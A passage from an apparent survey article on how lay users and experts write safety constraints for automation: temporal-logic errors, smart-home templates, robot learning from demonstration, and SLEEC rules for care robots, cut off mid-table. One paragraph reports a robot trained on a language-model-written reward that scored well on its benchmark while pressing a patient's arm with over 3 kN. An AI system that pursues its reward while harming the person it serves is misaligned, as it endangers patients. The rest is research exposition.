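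Landers trained with those six people's weights touched down on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the other five. The groups were tiny and results varied widely within them, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain. The domain expert was also one of the researchers. Still, the arrangement is promising because the expert only has to recognize good behavior, while the engineer handles the numbers. Participants with the score still adjusted their weights an average of 44 times, so the work was not quick.

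People without AI expertise may specify simple rewards better than researchers tend to assume. In *Goals vs. Rewards* (Rani, Booth and Sreedharan, 2025), 15 people watched videos of a robot or a self-driving car and tried to specify an objective that would produce the same behavior. Each person wrote both goals, which are facts that must be true at the end, and rewards for particular actions. They got 18% of the goals and 47% of the rewards right.

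The most common mistake with goals was including a fact that was true only partway through, such as "the robot is holding the suitcase" when the robot later puts it down. This confuses "at some moment" with "at the end", which LTL would express with different formulas. When the researchers changed the videos to show which facts stopped being true, five participants got 73% of the goals and 67% of the rewards right. Participants in the main study found rewards more demanding than goals and spent almost twice as long on them.

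The 47% happens to equal the share of Booth's practitioners whose reward functions worked in every layout. This match is not evidence that the two groups are equally skilled, because copying a behavior from a video is much easier than choosing reward values for situations one hasn't seen.

Having a language model write the reward function does not remove the underlying difficulty. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares methods that do this. In one simulated task, a robot trained this way had to scratch a patient's itch. It scored well on the benchmark's own reward but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. A separate constraint could have ruled this out. Hoxha and colleagues write one for a surgical robot, requiring its force on the patient to stay below a maximum except while it is puncturing tissue.

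### Which errors training reduces

Some errors seem to disappear quickly. Beginners in the 2024 study often thought that X(X(X Red)) described three red states in a row, when it describes only the state three steps ahead. The 57 students in the 2022 study had attended four lectures, and 95% of them correctly answered a question about whether X constrains the current state as well as the next one.

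A missing "always" becomes less common with training but does not go away. It appeared in 23 of the 41 wrong formulas by students who had only read a textbook chapter, in 23 of 76 after a lecture, and in two of 32 at the symposium. The questions differed, which may account for part of the drop. In the 2022 study, a missing "always" was still the researchers' most common writing error.

Confusion about "until" lasts longer. Half of the 57 taught students and nine of the 11 later ones misread U at least once, overlooking that its second part must eventually happen. Only two of the 29 researchers did so when translating formulas into English, though each researcher answered fewer questions. Even specialists can publish this mistake. Czepa and colleagues present ¬activity2 U activity1 as a correct translation of the rule "activity 2 must not happen unless activity 1 has already happened". A trace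 in which neither activity ever happens satisfies the English rule but violates the formula, which requires activity 1 to happen eventually. Weak until, which the same article defines, would have avoided the problem.

The error that seems most likely to persist after training concerns "eventually", written F. Suppose a warning horn must sound exactly once, and h means "the horn sounds". Many people would write F(h ∧ X G ¬h), where ∧ means "and", to say that at some point the horn sounds and then never sounds again. A trace in which the horn sounds five times satisfies this formula, because the horn never sounds after the fifth time. They mean the first time the horn sounds, but F can refer to any of them. A correct version is ¬h U (h ∧ X G ¬h), which also requires the horn to be silent beforehand.

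At the symposium, this error accounted for eight of the 32 wrong formulas, more than any other error that Greenman and colleagues could identify. Fewer than eight people made it, since those who did tended to repeat it in both versions of the logic. Four researchers' answers in the 2022 study relied on the same assumption, and so did a published robotics paper. Knowing what each operator means may not be enough to prevent the error. The formula accepts every trace in which the horn sounds once, so the author is unlikely to notice the mistake without trying one in which it sounds twice.

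## Letting users build rules from templates

To keep lay users from leaving operators out of formulas, many tools offer templates, which are sentences with blanks. The user fills the blanks from a menu, and software produces the logic. Templates resemble the controlled languages that professionals use but offer far fewer choices. Most research on templates concerns homes and offices, where people without technical training already automate lights, locks and heating.

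### From a menu to a formula

In *AutoTap*, Zhang, He and colleagues describe a tool with seven templates, including "[state] should [always/never] be active while [state]". The user chooses "always" or "never" and picks the states from lists. At the packing cell, the supervisor could choose "arm is fast", "never" and "person is in the cell".

The tool stores a formula for each version of the template. For "never", the formula is ¬F(first state ∧ second state). In the symbols of the previous section, the supervisor's choices produce ¬F(¬s ∧ p). This means there is no moment, now or later, when the arm is fast and a person is in the cell. It is equivalent to G(p → s), the formula that gave the right verdict on every packing-cell trace.

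To find out which templates people needed, Zhang and colleagues asked 71 owners of smart devices for ten statements each about what their homes should always or never do. Nearly all the statements fitted the seven patterns. One statement was "The stove should always be off if no one is home." People's answers depended partly on whether they had seen examples first. Plain statements about one device, such as keeping the refrigerator on, made up 41% of the answers from people who saw no examples, but only 15% from people who saw four.

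Users who build rules from templates still have to think of the hazards themselves. McCall, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Usable Security Analysis Tools for Trigger-Action Programming*, surveyed smart-home users, and 92% rated home safety as important. But when 174 of them described what they used or would use automation for, fewer than 6% mentioned safety. Comfort and convenience came up in 69% of the answers.

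### Events and states

Most home-automation services use trigger-action rules instead of properties. A typical rule is "If it begins to rain, then close the window." Zhang and colleagues point out that this rule does not keep the window closed in the rain, because somebody may open it five minutes later. The user wants to maintain a lasting state, but the rule responds only to an event, which is a change at one moment.

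The same confusion could hurt someone at the packing cell. If the arm keeps its speed until it receives a new command, and the packing program commands full speed at the start of each batch, then the rule "If a person enters, slow down" would slow the arm only until the next batch, even if the person is still inside. The rule "While a person is inside, stay slow" would keep it slow until the person leaves.

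| What happens | Still inside | "If a person enters, slow down" | "While a person is inside, stay slow" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana enters | Ana | Slow | Slow |
| A new batch starts | Ana | Full speed | Slow |
| Ben enters | Ana and Ben | Slow | Slow |
| Ana leaves | Ben | Slow | Slow |
| Ben leaves | Nobody | Slow | Full speed allowed |

Under the event rule, the arm runs fast beside Ana when the new batch starts. It also stays slow after everyone has gone. An author would probably notice this second error sooner because it delays the work. Adding "If a person leaves, return to full speed" to correct it would make the arm speed up when Ana leaves, while Ben is still inside.

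In *Supporting Mental Model Accuracy in Trigger-Action Programming*, Huang and Cakmak asked 60 online participants, about half with no programming experience, when the actions in various rules would happen. Participants interpreted two of the conditions differently, although both are states and the sentences have the same form. For a rule beginning "If it is between 3:00 and 4:00 pm", 46 said the action could happen at any time during that hour. For "If it is raining", only six said it could happen at any time during the rain, and most expected it when the rain started or within ten minutes.

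Participants also disagreed about how actions end. When an event turned the lights on, 56% of answers said the lights would stay on indefinitely. When a state turned them on, 33% did, so most people expected the lights to go off again without another rule.

In a second study, 42 people wrote rules themselves. One task was to keep the thermostat off as much as possible but set it to 72°F whenever the outside temperature was below 40°F. Thirty-three participants wrote a rule to turn the heating on and no rule to turn it off. Only six wrote both. Some of the 33 may have forgotten the second rule, but others probably thought the first rule was enough. In a later question about a similar rule, 15 of the 42 expected the thermostat to turn itself off when the snow stopped.

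Huang and Cakmak suggest using "when" for events and "while" or "as long as" for states. They also suggest offering to create the rule that undoes an action. They did not test these changes, but "while" was the clearest opening word for the professionals whom Fischbach and colleagues surveyed.

These mistakes also occur outside experiments. Nandi and Ernst analysed 96 rules that users had written for openHAB, an open-source home-automation platform, and found that 80% had too few triggers to behave correctly.

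Users may not find the fault in a rule by rereading it. Brackenbury, Deora and colleagues (2019), in *How Users Interpret Bugs in Trigger-Action Programming*, identified ten classes of fault, involving the order of actions, timing and mistaken expectations. They showed 153 people a series of rules, half of them faulty, and asked what each rule would do. For most classes, people found it harder to predict what a rule would do if it contained the fault.

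### Stating what must hold instead of what to do

If people struggle to work out which events matter, they might do better by stating the property they want and letting software write the rules. AutoTap, for example, takes the property that the window is never open in the rain and generates one rule for when rain begins and another for when somebody opens the window during rain.

Zhang and colleagues randomly assigned 78 online participants to write either trigger-action rules or properties. Each participant attempted seven of 14 tasks. On every task, a larger share of people succeeded with properties, and the difference was statistically significant for five tasks. Properties helped mostly on tasks where a correct answer needed several rules. In one task, a robot vacuum cleaner kept getting stuck on a curtain cord when the curtains were open. Fewer than 5% of people writing rules covered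 both the vacuum starting and the curtains opening, while over 55% of people writing properties solved the task.

This comparison favors properties somewhat, because the tasks came from wishes that people had already expressed as properties. Participants gave the property tool an average usability score of 63, compared with 70 for the rule tool, although this difference could be due to chance.

A common mistake in the vacuum task was to choose "should always occur together" for the open curtains and the running vacuum, which makes the vacuum start whenever somebody opens the curtains. The participants may have chosen "always" because they wanted their rule to apply at all times, without noticing that the word was part of the rule itself.

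McCall and colleagues found the same problem when they asked their 174 participants, 84% of whom had no background in computing, to fill in templates for three goals. The table shows the percentage who filled in each template correctly.

| Goal | "[state] should [always/never] be active while [state]" | "[state] and [state] should [always/never] occur together" |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the windows closed when it rains | 67% | 37% |
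| Keep the room below 73°F at night | 39% | 7% |
| Keep the dryer off until 5 pm | 75% | Not tested |

For the window goal, 89% of the people who chose "never occur together" succeeded, while everyone who chose "always occur together" failed. With a simpler template, "I [always/never] want [state]", 98% of answers for the same goal were correct. A small change in wording can evidently have a large effect on accuracy, so a designer cannot assume that a template is easy to use because it looks like plain English.

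### EnvGuard and errors about time

*EnvGuard* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2023) tested a tool with eight templates, some of which let the user name an effect instead of a device. For example, a user can require more brightness whenever somebody is in the laboratory. The tool looks up what produces brightness, so the user does not have to remember that opening the curtains can also work. It then writes a formula that accepts either the light being on or, when it is not dark outside, the curtains being open.

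The 21 participants were software engineering students who knew the office and the home in the study. Eight had used and developed similar automation, and 13 had not. After a tutorial, a demonstration and questions to check their understanding, each student turned the same 20 written requirements into properties. Ten requirements concerned states, such as keeping windows closed in the rain, and the other ten concerned sequences in time, such as turning the lights off within 30 seconds of a room emptying. Four experts checked the resulting 420 properties and found 29 that did not match the requirements.

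| Kind of property | Written | Incorrect | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| States | 210 | 8 | 3.8% |
| Sequences in time | 210 | 21 | 10.0% |
| All | 420 | 29 | 6.9% |

Sun and colleagues found in interviews that most of the errors came from misunderstanding when a violation begins. One requirement was that an air purifier must start in an occupied room within ten minutes of the air becoming poor. Four of the 21 students counted the ten minutes from when the air became poor, whether or not anyone was in the room. Their version is an over-restriction because it makes the purifier run in empty rooms.

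Experience with automation made little difference to speed. The published times average about four minutes per property for both groups. Sun and colleagues did not report errors by group, so the study cannot show whether experience made the students more accurate.

The overall error rate of 6.9% is far below the rates in McCall and colleagues' survey, but the EnvGuard participants were closer to engineers than to lay users and received more preparation. Their requirements were also worded much like the templates, as in "windows should not be opened when it is raining", whereas Zhang and colleagues deliberately reworded their tasks so that the right template would not be obvious. A person at home starts with a worry about wet carpets and has to find both the property and the template, so the EnvGuard figure probably underestimates the error rate for lay users.

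### What the menu leaves out

The students with development experience told Sun and colleagues that the templates were not sufficient for more complicated properties. Zhang and colleagues give the example that the seven templates in their own tool cannot express the rule that a red light must always be followed by green or yellow, although the formula, G(red → X(green ∨ yellow)), is short. Both tools let experts write formulas directly, but this brings back the errors that templates were meant to prevent.

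*Bridging the gap between natural user expression with complex automation programming* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a general trade-off, in which the easy methods handle only simple rules and the powerful ones take training. The paper's own system, which uses a language model to interpret speech and gestures, matched users' intentions to workable rules with 91.7% accuracy.

Adding a state to the menu can sometimes make up for a missing template. Suppose the packing arm must stay still after an emergency stop until somebody presses reset. AutoTap has no template for "until", but an engineer could add a state called "waiting for reset" to the menu. The supervisor could then write "[arm is moving] should [never] be active while [waiting for reset]".

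With templates, the supervisor depends on whoever wrote the menu of options. For the EnvGuard office, developers had to supply 1,518 lines describing 74 devices and 92 lines describing six spaces. The supervisor may also choose an entry such as "person is in the cell" without knowing that the floor scanner has a blind spot above the conveyor.

Specialists can make mistakes in the templates as well, and every rule built from a faulty template will contain the same error. EnvGuard's published translation of "[state] should last [more] than [time]" appears to be an example. For a light that must stay on for more than 30 seconds, it gives G(on → G[0, 30] on), where G[0, 30] means "at every moment in the next 30 seconds". If the light is on now, it must still be on in 30 seconds. The formula then applies again and requires another 30 seconds, and so on, so the rule never allows the light to go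 off.

AutoTap's version avoids this by tracking how long the light has already been on. EnvGuard's running software may avoid it too, if it starts its timer only when the light comes on. None of the 20 requirements in the EnvGuard study set a minimum duration, so the students could not have exposed the problem. But at least one person in Zhang and colleagues' first study wanted such a rule, which was that lights stay on for at least 30 seconds each time.

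### From homes to machines

The confusion between events and states probably carries over to robots, because it comes from how people use words like "if" and not from anything particular to lights or windows. In a trial of PRogramAR, a system that shows a robot's planned behavior in augmented reality, 17 people aged 18 to 83 used trigger-action rules to program a robot to help them with three tasks. Success at programming tasks is weaker evidence that people can write safety constraints, since a robot can endanger someone while completing its task.

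Sun and colleagues monitored their office and home for 14 days, and experts labelled 578 violations of the 20 properties. By the published counts, the automation caused only 33. The rest came from people's actions and changes in the surroundings, so inspecting the automation alone would not reveal them. The case for stating properties may be even stronger around machines, since people also walk in and out of a packing cell whatever its software does.

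But a brief violation is often tolerable in a home. AutoTap's rules close the window after somebody has opened it in the rain, and a few drops on the sill do no harm. A robot arm that starts to slow down only after somebody has entered its workspace may already have hit them. A tool for such machines would have to produce rules that prevent the violation.

Home tools also simplify measurements. EnvGuard, for example, divides temperature into high, medium and low. But a rule for the arm needs specific values for speed and distance, and an engineer would have to supply them before the supervisor could choose "arm is fast" from a menu.

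## Letting users set limits by demonstrating a task to a robot

A supervisor who can't find the right template on a menu may still be able to show the robot what to do. In programming by demonstration, a person guides or steers a robot through a task, and software turns the recording into a program. The user doesn't have to write rules, so nobody writes down what the robot must avoid.

### From a guided arm to a program

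*A Practical Roadmap to Learning from Demonstration for Robotic Manipulators in Manufacturing* (2024) describes three ways to give a demonstration. The user can push the robot's arm through the movement by hand (kinesthetic teaching), steer it from a distance (teleoperation) or perform the task while the robot observes. Kinesthetic teaching works roughly as follows:

1. *Guiding.* The robot supports the weight of its own arm, and the user moves it by hand.
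2. *Recording.* Sensors in the joints measure the arm's position. The software records either the whole path or only a few key positions, which the user marks with a button or a spoken command.
3. *Generalizing.* The software combines one or more demonstrations into a model of the task. With whole paths, it may fit a statistical model that smooths out the differences between them. With key positions, it calculates a movement from each one to the next. Some systems also adapt the task to new starting points.
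4. *Replaying.* The robot performs the task, and the user can give another demonstration if something goes wrong.

Suppose the supervisor at the packing cell teaches the arm to carry parcels from the belt to a pallet 2.0 m away. A packer is working at a bench between the two, so the supervisor guides the gripper around the bench along a 2.6 m path. Replaying this path is safe as long as nothing changes. If somebody moves the pallet, the software has to plan a new path, but it can't determine from the recording whether the arm may pass over the bench, because the recording contains only a path that avoids it.

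### Inferring what the user avoided

A demonstration directly shows what a robot may do, but it shows what the robot must not do only through the routes the user could have taken but didn't. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) presents a method for inferring constraints from those routes.

They assume that the user keeps some known cost, such as the length of the path, as low as safety allows. If the supervisor chose a 2.6 m path, every shorter path must break a rule that she knows and the software does not. Writing c for the cost and ξ* for the demonstrated path, the forbidden paths are

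{ξ : c(ξ) < c(ξ*), and ξ obeys the known limits}.

The known limits include how the robot can move and where the task starts and ends.

A forbidden path must pass through at least one forbidden place, but it may be unclear which. The software divides the space into squares and assigns each one 0 if it is allowed or 1 if it is forbidden. These values must add up to 0 along a demonstrated path and to at least 1 along each shorter path. In the example below, squares A, B, C and D lie on the direct line from belt to pallet, and E, F and G lie to one side.

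| Path | Length | Squares crossed | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrated | 2.6 m | A, E, F, G, D | All five are allowed |
| Direct | 2.0 m | A, B, C, D | B or C is forbidden, or both |
| Shortcut | 2.4 m | A, B, F, G, D | B is forbidden |

The shortcut is informative because the demonstration has already shown that every square on it except B is allowed. Chou and colleagues generate many shorter paths by computer and can vary a small part of the demonstration at a time to make the forbidden places easier to locate.

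Whether square C is forbidden remains uncertain. In the paper's example, a grid of 25 squares allowed about 33.6 million combinations of forbidden squares. Four demonstrations reduced these to 256 when the software used only the squares that the demonstrator had crossed, and to three when it also used the shorter paths that the demonstrator had not taken. More demonstrations could not have settled which of the three was right, because no task had a shorter path that crossed only one of the uncertain squares.

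### Needless detours and missing hazards

Suppose instead that there is no bench, and a new employee takes the 2.6 m path only because he finds the arm's elbow awkward to move. The software would still infer that B is forbidden, and this over-restriction would lengthen every delivery. If somebody later demonstrated the direct route, the values along it would have to add up to 0 and also to at least 1. This contradiction would at least show that one of the demonstrations was misleading.

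Chou and colleagues' method can allow for imperfect demonstrators. If a demonstration's cost may exceed that of the best safe path by up to a fraction δ, only paths with a cost below c(ξ*)/(1 + δ) are certain to be forbidden. The table applies this rule to the 2.6 m demonstration.

| Allowance for a needless detour (δ) | Paths certain to be forbidden | What the software can conclude |
|---|---|---|
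| None | Shorter than 2.60 m | B is forbidden |
| 5% | Shorter than 2.48 m | B is forbidden |
| 10% | Shorter than 2.36 m | B or C is forbidden, or both |
| 30% | Shorter than 2.00 m | Nothing |

With a 30% allowance, clumsiness alone could explain the detour. An engineer has to choose the allowance, probably without knowing how skilled the demonstrators will be. If it is too small, the robot will infer constraints that don't exist, and if it is too large, the robot will miss real ones.

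The researchers tried a more gradual version on human driving in a simulator, where people had to steer around a box and between some trees. They treated any path with a cost below 90% of the demonstration's as certainly forbidden, and lowered that probability steadily to zero as the cost rose to 100%. Under this rule, the 2.4 m shortcut would have a 77% chance of being forbidden. The recovered map of forbidden places was less accurate than in their other experiments, as they had expected with imperfect demonstrations.

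Later methods deal with some of this uncertainty. *Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations* (2020) finds all the constraints that fit the demonstrations instead of just one. But *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) still assumes that each demonstration is locally optimal, meaning that no small change could improve it without breaking a constraint. A hand-guided path that wobbles in open space violates this assumption.

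A demonstration that omits a hazard is more dangerous than one that includes a needless detour. Suppose the supervisor gives her demonstration after the packer has gone home, and guides the arm straight over the bench. No path is shorter, so the software cannot infer a constraint. Since the method assumes that demonstrations are safe, it also marks all four squares on the direct line as allowed. The supervisor knows that the arm must not swing over somebody's head, but with the packer gone, she had no reason to demonstrate it.

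Even when the packer is present, the software may learn the wrong constraint. If the supervisor was avoiding the packer, the software could treat the space the packer occupied as forbidden, and the restriction would stay there when the packer moved to the other end of the bench. Chou and colleagues' method can also learn constraints on other quantities, which might include the distance to the nearest person, but an engineer has to choose the quantity in advance and the robot has to be able to measure it.

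### Paths, key positions and forgotten obstacles

Whether a supervisor records the arm's whole path or only key positions affects which safety information is kept. Replaying a recorded path around the bench keeps the arm clear of the packer even if the software infers no constraint. If the supervisor saves only the positions at the belt and the pallet, the arm may move straight between them instead of going around the bench.

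Akgun, Cakmak and colleagues (2012), in *Trajectories and Keyframes for Kinesthetic Teaching*, compared the two approaches in a study of 34 students with no experience in robotics or machine learning. The students taught a humanoid robot gestures, such as a salute, and practical tasks, such as inserting a block through a hole without touching other blocks. They could watch the robot perform what it had learned and then give more demonstrations. The table shows the results for the practical tasks.

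| Recording method | Success | Partial success | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole path | 16 | 9 | 9 |
| Key positions | 9 | 14 | 11 |

Students who used key positions often forgot to record the ones that would steer the arm around obstacles. Many added these after watching the robot hit something. Others stopped at partial success, which could mean reaching the goal despite a collision. Akgun and colleagues note that nobody had explicitly told the students to avoid collisions. Without such an instruction, some apparently judged the result by whether the robot finished the task.

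Practice may explain part of the difference. Students could rehearse before recording, and they rehearsed very little in only four sessions with whole paths, compared with 17 with key positions. Later in the experiment, 22 of the students edited a slightly faulty set of key positions, and 14 succeeded. They had taught the robot several times by then, so experience may explain some of this improvement too.

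Key positions caused similar surprises in *Teaching People How to Teach Robots*, in which Cakmak and Takayama left 30 people, aged 19 to 70, alone with a two-armed robot. Everyone had a one-page manual. Ten also had a written tutorial, and another ten had a video of less than four minutes. Participants had to teach the robot to move a pill bottle in three different ways and to fold a towel.

The video worked best. All ten people who watched it succeeded at the first two tasks. Only one of them asked for technical help, compared with eight of the ten who had only the manual. But instructions for operating a robot may not explain how it will move. One person who watched the video reported in the survey that the robot took the quickest route between saved positions, which "caused the arm to knock into the table". Another participant was unsure whether the robot was saving the whole movement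 or only separate positions, and linked this uncertainty to the elbow bumping the table.

These participants knew that the arm should not hit the table, but they made a false assumption about what the robot had recorded. An engineer familiar with the system would be less likely to make this mistake.

### Practice and the quality of demonstrations

*Quantifying Teaching Behaviour in Robot Learning from Demonstration* (2019) lists three problems caused by poor teaching: situations the teacher never demonstrated, ambiguous demonstrations and unsuccessful ones. An undemonstrated situation is much like an omission in a written rule. The supervisor's demonstration over the empty bench has this problem, although anyone judging it by its smoothness would think it was very good.

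*Characterizing Input Methods* (2019) reports that people often add extra movement when they guide a robot arm by hand. *How Should We Teach Robots?* (2026) compares hand guiding with joystick and gesture control. In that study, successful demonstrators moved more smoothly and seemed to plan the whole task before starting. The robot was less likely to replay a demonstration successfully if the user had hesitated a lot or kept changing the arm's orientation. Users' later attempts were usually more direct.

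This matters for inferring constraints because a direct demonstrator needs a smaller allowance for detours. A calculation using Chou and colleagues' rule shows that if practice reduced the supervisor's needless movement from 30% to 5%, square B could be identified from her 2.6 m path, from which nothing could be inferred before. None of these studies tested whether practice leads to more accurate safety constraints.

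Researchers have had some success training people to give better demonstrations. *Training Humans to Train Robots Dynamic Motor Skills* (2021) gives teachers a score of 100 × |det Φ|, where Φ is a matrix describing their examples. The determinant is large when the examples differ in useful ways and close to zero when they nearly repeat each other. For two examples, each represented by a two-number vector scaled to length 1, the score is 100 if the vectors are at right angles and 50 if they are 30 degrees apart. Training with this score reduced the error in a robot pendulum's learned skill by up to 66.5%.

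*Using Machine Teaching to Boost Novices' Robot Teaching Skill* (2024) found that most people without guidance varied the direction of their example movements but not the size. People with guidance taught better, and the improvement lasted and carried over to other skills. *Training People to Reward Robots* (2025) also found that guidance improved demonstrations of tasks people had not practised.

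Even a varied set of examples may omit the hazard. Cakmak and Thomaz (2014) explain that a good teacher of a category chooses examples close to its boundary, because these leave the learner the least room for error. In an earlier study, *Optimality of Human Teachers for Robot Learners*, they found that people fall short of this ideal in several ways when nobody tells them how to teach. For a safety limit, the ideal example would be a path that only just avoids the danger. A cautious supervisor has good reason to keep the arm well away from the packer, so a robot that learns from her path may learn a larger forbidden area than necessary.

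Another problem is that filtering out poor demonstrations could remove those that show a safety limit. *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning* (2026) describes a way to rank demonstrations, including some by an older adult who steered a robot to open a microwave. The researchers trained robots on each person's full set and on a version without the lowest-ranked 40%. This may improve a robot's performance on a task. But a ranking that favored direct and consistent paths could remove the only demonstration in which the user steered the arm around someone who had stepped in front of it.

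### What the studies measured

A robot can complete its task unsafely. *Demonstration Based Explainable AI for Learning from Demonstration Methods* (2024) measured performance as the percentage of starting points from which the robot reached its goal, and teaching efficiency as that percentage divided by the number of demonstrations. It adapted these measures from work by Sena and colleagues and by Sakr and colleagues. A robot that reached the goal from 80% of starting points after ten demonstrations would score 8 for efficiency, however close it came to a person on the way.

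Only a few studies looked at safety or collisions. *Benchmark for Skill Learning from Demonstration* (2019) examined how demonstrators' experience affects performance. Researchers filmed a robot carrying out tasks 720 times, and five online workers rated each video and could mark the robot's behavior as unsafe. *ARCap* (2024) tested a headset that gives people feedback while they demonstrate, using one task designed to show whether the feedback helped them avoid collisions. *Training industrial end-user programmers with interactive tutorials* (Ritschel, Sawant and colleagues, 2022) trained 79 professional users of a robot programming tool and measured only their ordinary task performance.

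| Study | Participants | Main measure | Evidence about safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akgun and colleagues | 34 students | Success at the task | Collisions could lower the score |
| Cakmak and Takayama | 30 novices | Success, time and requests for help | A few survey comments |
| *Benchmark for Skill Learning from Demonstration* | Demonstrators, with online workers as judges | Ratings of 720 videos | Opinions of the online workers |
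| *Demonstration Based Explainable AI for Learning from Demonstration Methods* | 26 university staff and students | Share of starting points that led to the goal | None |
| *ARCap* | 20 people, half new to robot learning | Whether a robot could replay the recording | One task about avoiding collisions |
| Ritschel and colleagues | 79 professional users | Task performance | None |

The video ratings are the most direct evidence of safety here, but the main question was whether the robot had completed its task "efficiently and safely", so a low rating could mean that it was only slow. The separate "unsafe" label helps, although online workers can't tell from a video how hard the arm would hit somebody. In the ARCap study, a collision mattered because it could spoil the recording. None of these measures shows how often a robot taught by a novice would endanger a person nearby.

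### Adding warnings and explicit limits

Some tools check a user's program for hazards that the user may not have considered. Schoen, White and colleagues, in *CoFrame*, describe one for collaborative robots, which work near people without a fence. The user builds a program from blocks and positions, and a simulation checks it for dangers such as:

- collisions with the surroundings or between parts of the robot
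- pinch points, where the arm could trap somebody
- movement into the area that a person occupies
- fast movement in the direction of the gripper's fingers
- dangerous objects, such as an uncovered blade

These checks come from interviews with robotics experts, who considered safety alongside every other concern. In the example task, the robot assembles a knife. If the user tells it to carry the bare blade, CoFrame reports an error, and the user has to put the blade in a protective holder first. Users must correct errors, but they can mark warnings as fixed without changing the program.

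CoFrame can therefore supply some of an expert's knowledge about machines, but somebody has to give it information about the particular workplace, such as the area that the person occupies. If an engineer draws that area around the packer's usual position at the bench, the simulation will not warn about the corner of the conveyor where packers step wide to avoid falling parcels.

Schoen and colleagues had not yet tested the tool with users. White later tested a revised version with 13 novices and three industry experts (*Improving Human-Robot Collaboration through Abstraction and Scaffolding in Planning and Programming Interfaces*, 2025). The novices worked through a set of tasks for 30 minutes, and the experts explored the tool for 15. On a scale from −3 to 3, the novices' average ratings for different aspects of the tool ranged from 1.27 to 2.06, and the experts' from 0.08 to 1.47.

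These ratings show what people thought of CoFrame, but White did not measure whether its warnings made anyone's program safer. The novices had said they knew something about robots, and White recruited them from fields such as mechanical and electrical engineering, so they may have understood the warnings better than a shift supervisor would.

Users had to press a button to get feedback, and in the interviews, one novice described seeing no errors in the panel and assuming there was nothing to fix. Others noticed the warnings but could not find the part of the program they referred to. Automatic checks would address the first problem, but some users preferred to finish building the program before seeing any warnings because constant feedback would interrupt their thinking. A reasonable compromise would be to let people build without interruption but require a check before the robot moves.

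Warnings also help only if people use the tool. When White's team offered CoFrame to a small manufacturer, the company hesitated to try it before understanding what a collaborative robot could do. The researchers ended up studying the workers' assembly process and building the simulated program themselves.

Another approach is to let users state limits while they demonstrate. One of Cakmak and Takayama's participants suggested touching an obstacle with the gripper and saying "avoid", after which the robot would stay 20 cm away from it. The software would then no longer have to infer whether a detour was deliberate, which would solve part of the problem with inferred constraints. The supervisor could also mark the bench as forbidden on a day when nobody was working there.

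Akgun and colleagues proposed a system that combines speech with demonstration to describe movements rather than limits. A user says "Go here" to save a position and "Like this" to start recording a path. If a supervisor could also touch a bench and say "avoid", the software would have to determine whether she meant the bench itself, the space above it or anyone who works there. A gap of 20 cm may be plenty for a bench but far too small for a packer who could lean back at any moment.

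## Combining rules from lawyers, ethicists, psychologists and engineers

A robot that helps people dress at home needs rules about more than avoiding collisions. A lawyer may want it to collect as little personal data as possible, a psychologist may want it to respond when the user is upset, and an engineer has to work out whether either is possible. Each can write a sensible rule without noticing that it conflicts with someone else's. Researchers, many of them at the universities of York and Toronto, have developed a language for such rules called SLEEC (social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural), and software that checks whether a set of rules is consistent.

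### From a principle to a rule

*From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules* (Townsend, Paterson and colleagues, 2022) sets out a method for writing these rules. A group agrees on broad principles, such as privacy and respect for the user's autonomy, and chooses a practical stand-in for each, such as asking for consent. Roboticists list what the machine can sense and do, because a rule about distress is useless to a robot that cannot detect it. The group then writes a simple rule and looks for cases where following it would do harm.

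Their main example begins with a rule that the robot should open the curtains when the user tells it to. This respects the user's autonomy but not their privacy, so the group adds an exception: if the user is undressed, the robot keeps the curtains closed and explains why. Because a refusal could upset the user, they add a second exception that has the robot open the curtains if the user is highly distressed, even if they are undressed.

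A SLEEC rule has the form "when [trigger] then [response] within [time] unless [exception]". Triggers and responses are events, such as OpenCurtain. Exceptions depend on measures, which are facts the robot can check, such as underDressed. *Normative conflict resolution through human–autonomous agent interaction* (Townsend, Parnell and colleagues, 2025) reports that lawyers, ethicists, sociologists and psychologists recommended the word "unless". The alternative, "if A and not C, then B", is harder to read when a rule has several exceptions.

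"Unless" can still mislead. Feng, Townsend and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking*, give this example:

*when OpenCurtainRequest then OpenCurtain within 30 minutes unless underDressed*

The exception cancels the duty to open the curtains but does not forbid opening them, so a robot that opens them while the user is undressed still obeys the rule. The rule's writer would probably want the curtains to stay closed, and many readers would assume the rule requires this, much as practitioners often read "if" as "only if". To forbid opening the curtains, the writer has to give the exception its own response: "unless underDressed then not OpenCurtain within 30 minutes".

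People who know the language well can make similar mistakes. One of its creators co-wrote the 2025 paper on conflict resolution, which includes rules for a user who refuses medicine. Under the English rule for non-critical medicine, such as vitamins, the robot should not give the medicine and should count the refusals. The published SLEEC version requires the robot to count the refusal but does not stop it from giving the medicine. For critical medicine, the English rule allows a delay when the urgency is moderate or low, while the SLEEC version allows one only when it is low. These rules are illustrations and no robot was running them, but they show that people can still formalize rules incorrectly in a notation close to English.

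### A patient who has fallen

Feng and colleagues use two short rules to show how a conflict can arise:

- *when PatientFallen then ProvideCompanionship unless patientNotDeaf*
- *when CallSupport then not ProvideCompanionship*

Suppose a deaf patient falls and the robot calls for support at the same moment. The companionship rule requires the robot to keep the patient company and the support rule forbids this, so the robot must break one of them. If the patient can hear, the exception applies and the robot does not have to keep the patient company, so the rules no longer conflict.

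A reviewer could easily miss this conflict, because each rule looks reasonable alone and the problem arises only when a fall, a call and a deaf patient coincide. The double negative in "unless patientNotDeaf" makes it even harder to spot.

Software also detects a narrower conflict here than a nurse would. A SLEEC response with no time limit applies only at the moment of the trigger, so a robot could obey both rules by providing companionship for an instant and calling support a minute later. Whoever wrote the companionship rule presumably wanted the robot to stay until help arrived, but the rule defines companionship as a momentary event. People who automate their homes similarly confuse events with lasting states.

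### How software finds the faults

Feng and colleagues' tool, LEGOS-SLEEC, translates the rules into logic and passes them to a satisfiability checker, a program that either finds an example meeting a list of conditions or proves that none exists. Here, the examples are traces in which every event has a time.

| Fault | Meaning | What the checker looks for | The fault exists if |
|---|---|---|---|
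| Conflict | In some situation, the robot cannot obey one rule without breaking another | A history that has broken no rule so far, but in which other rules block a response that is now required | It finds one |
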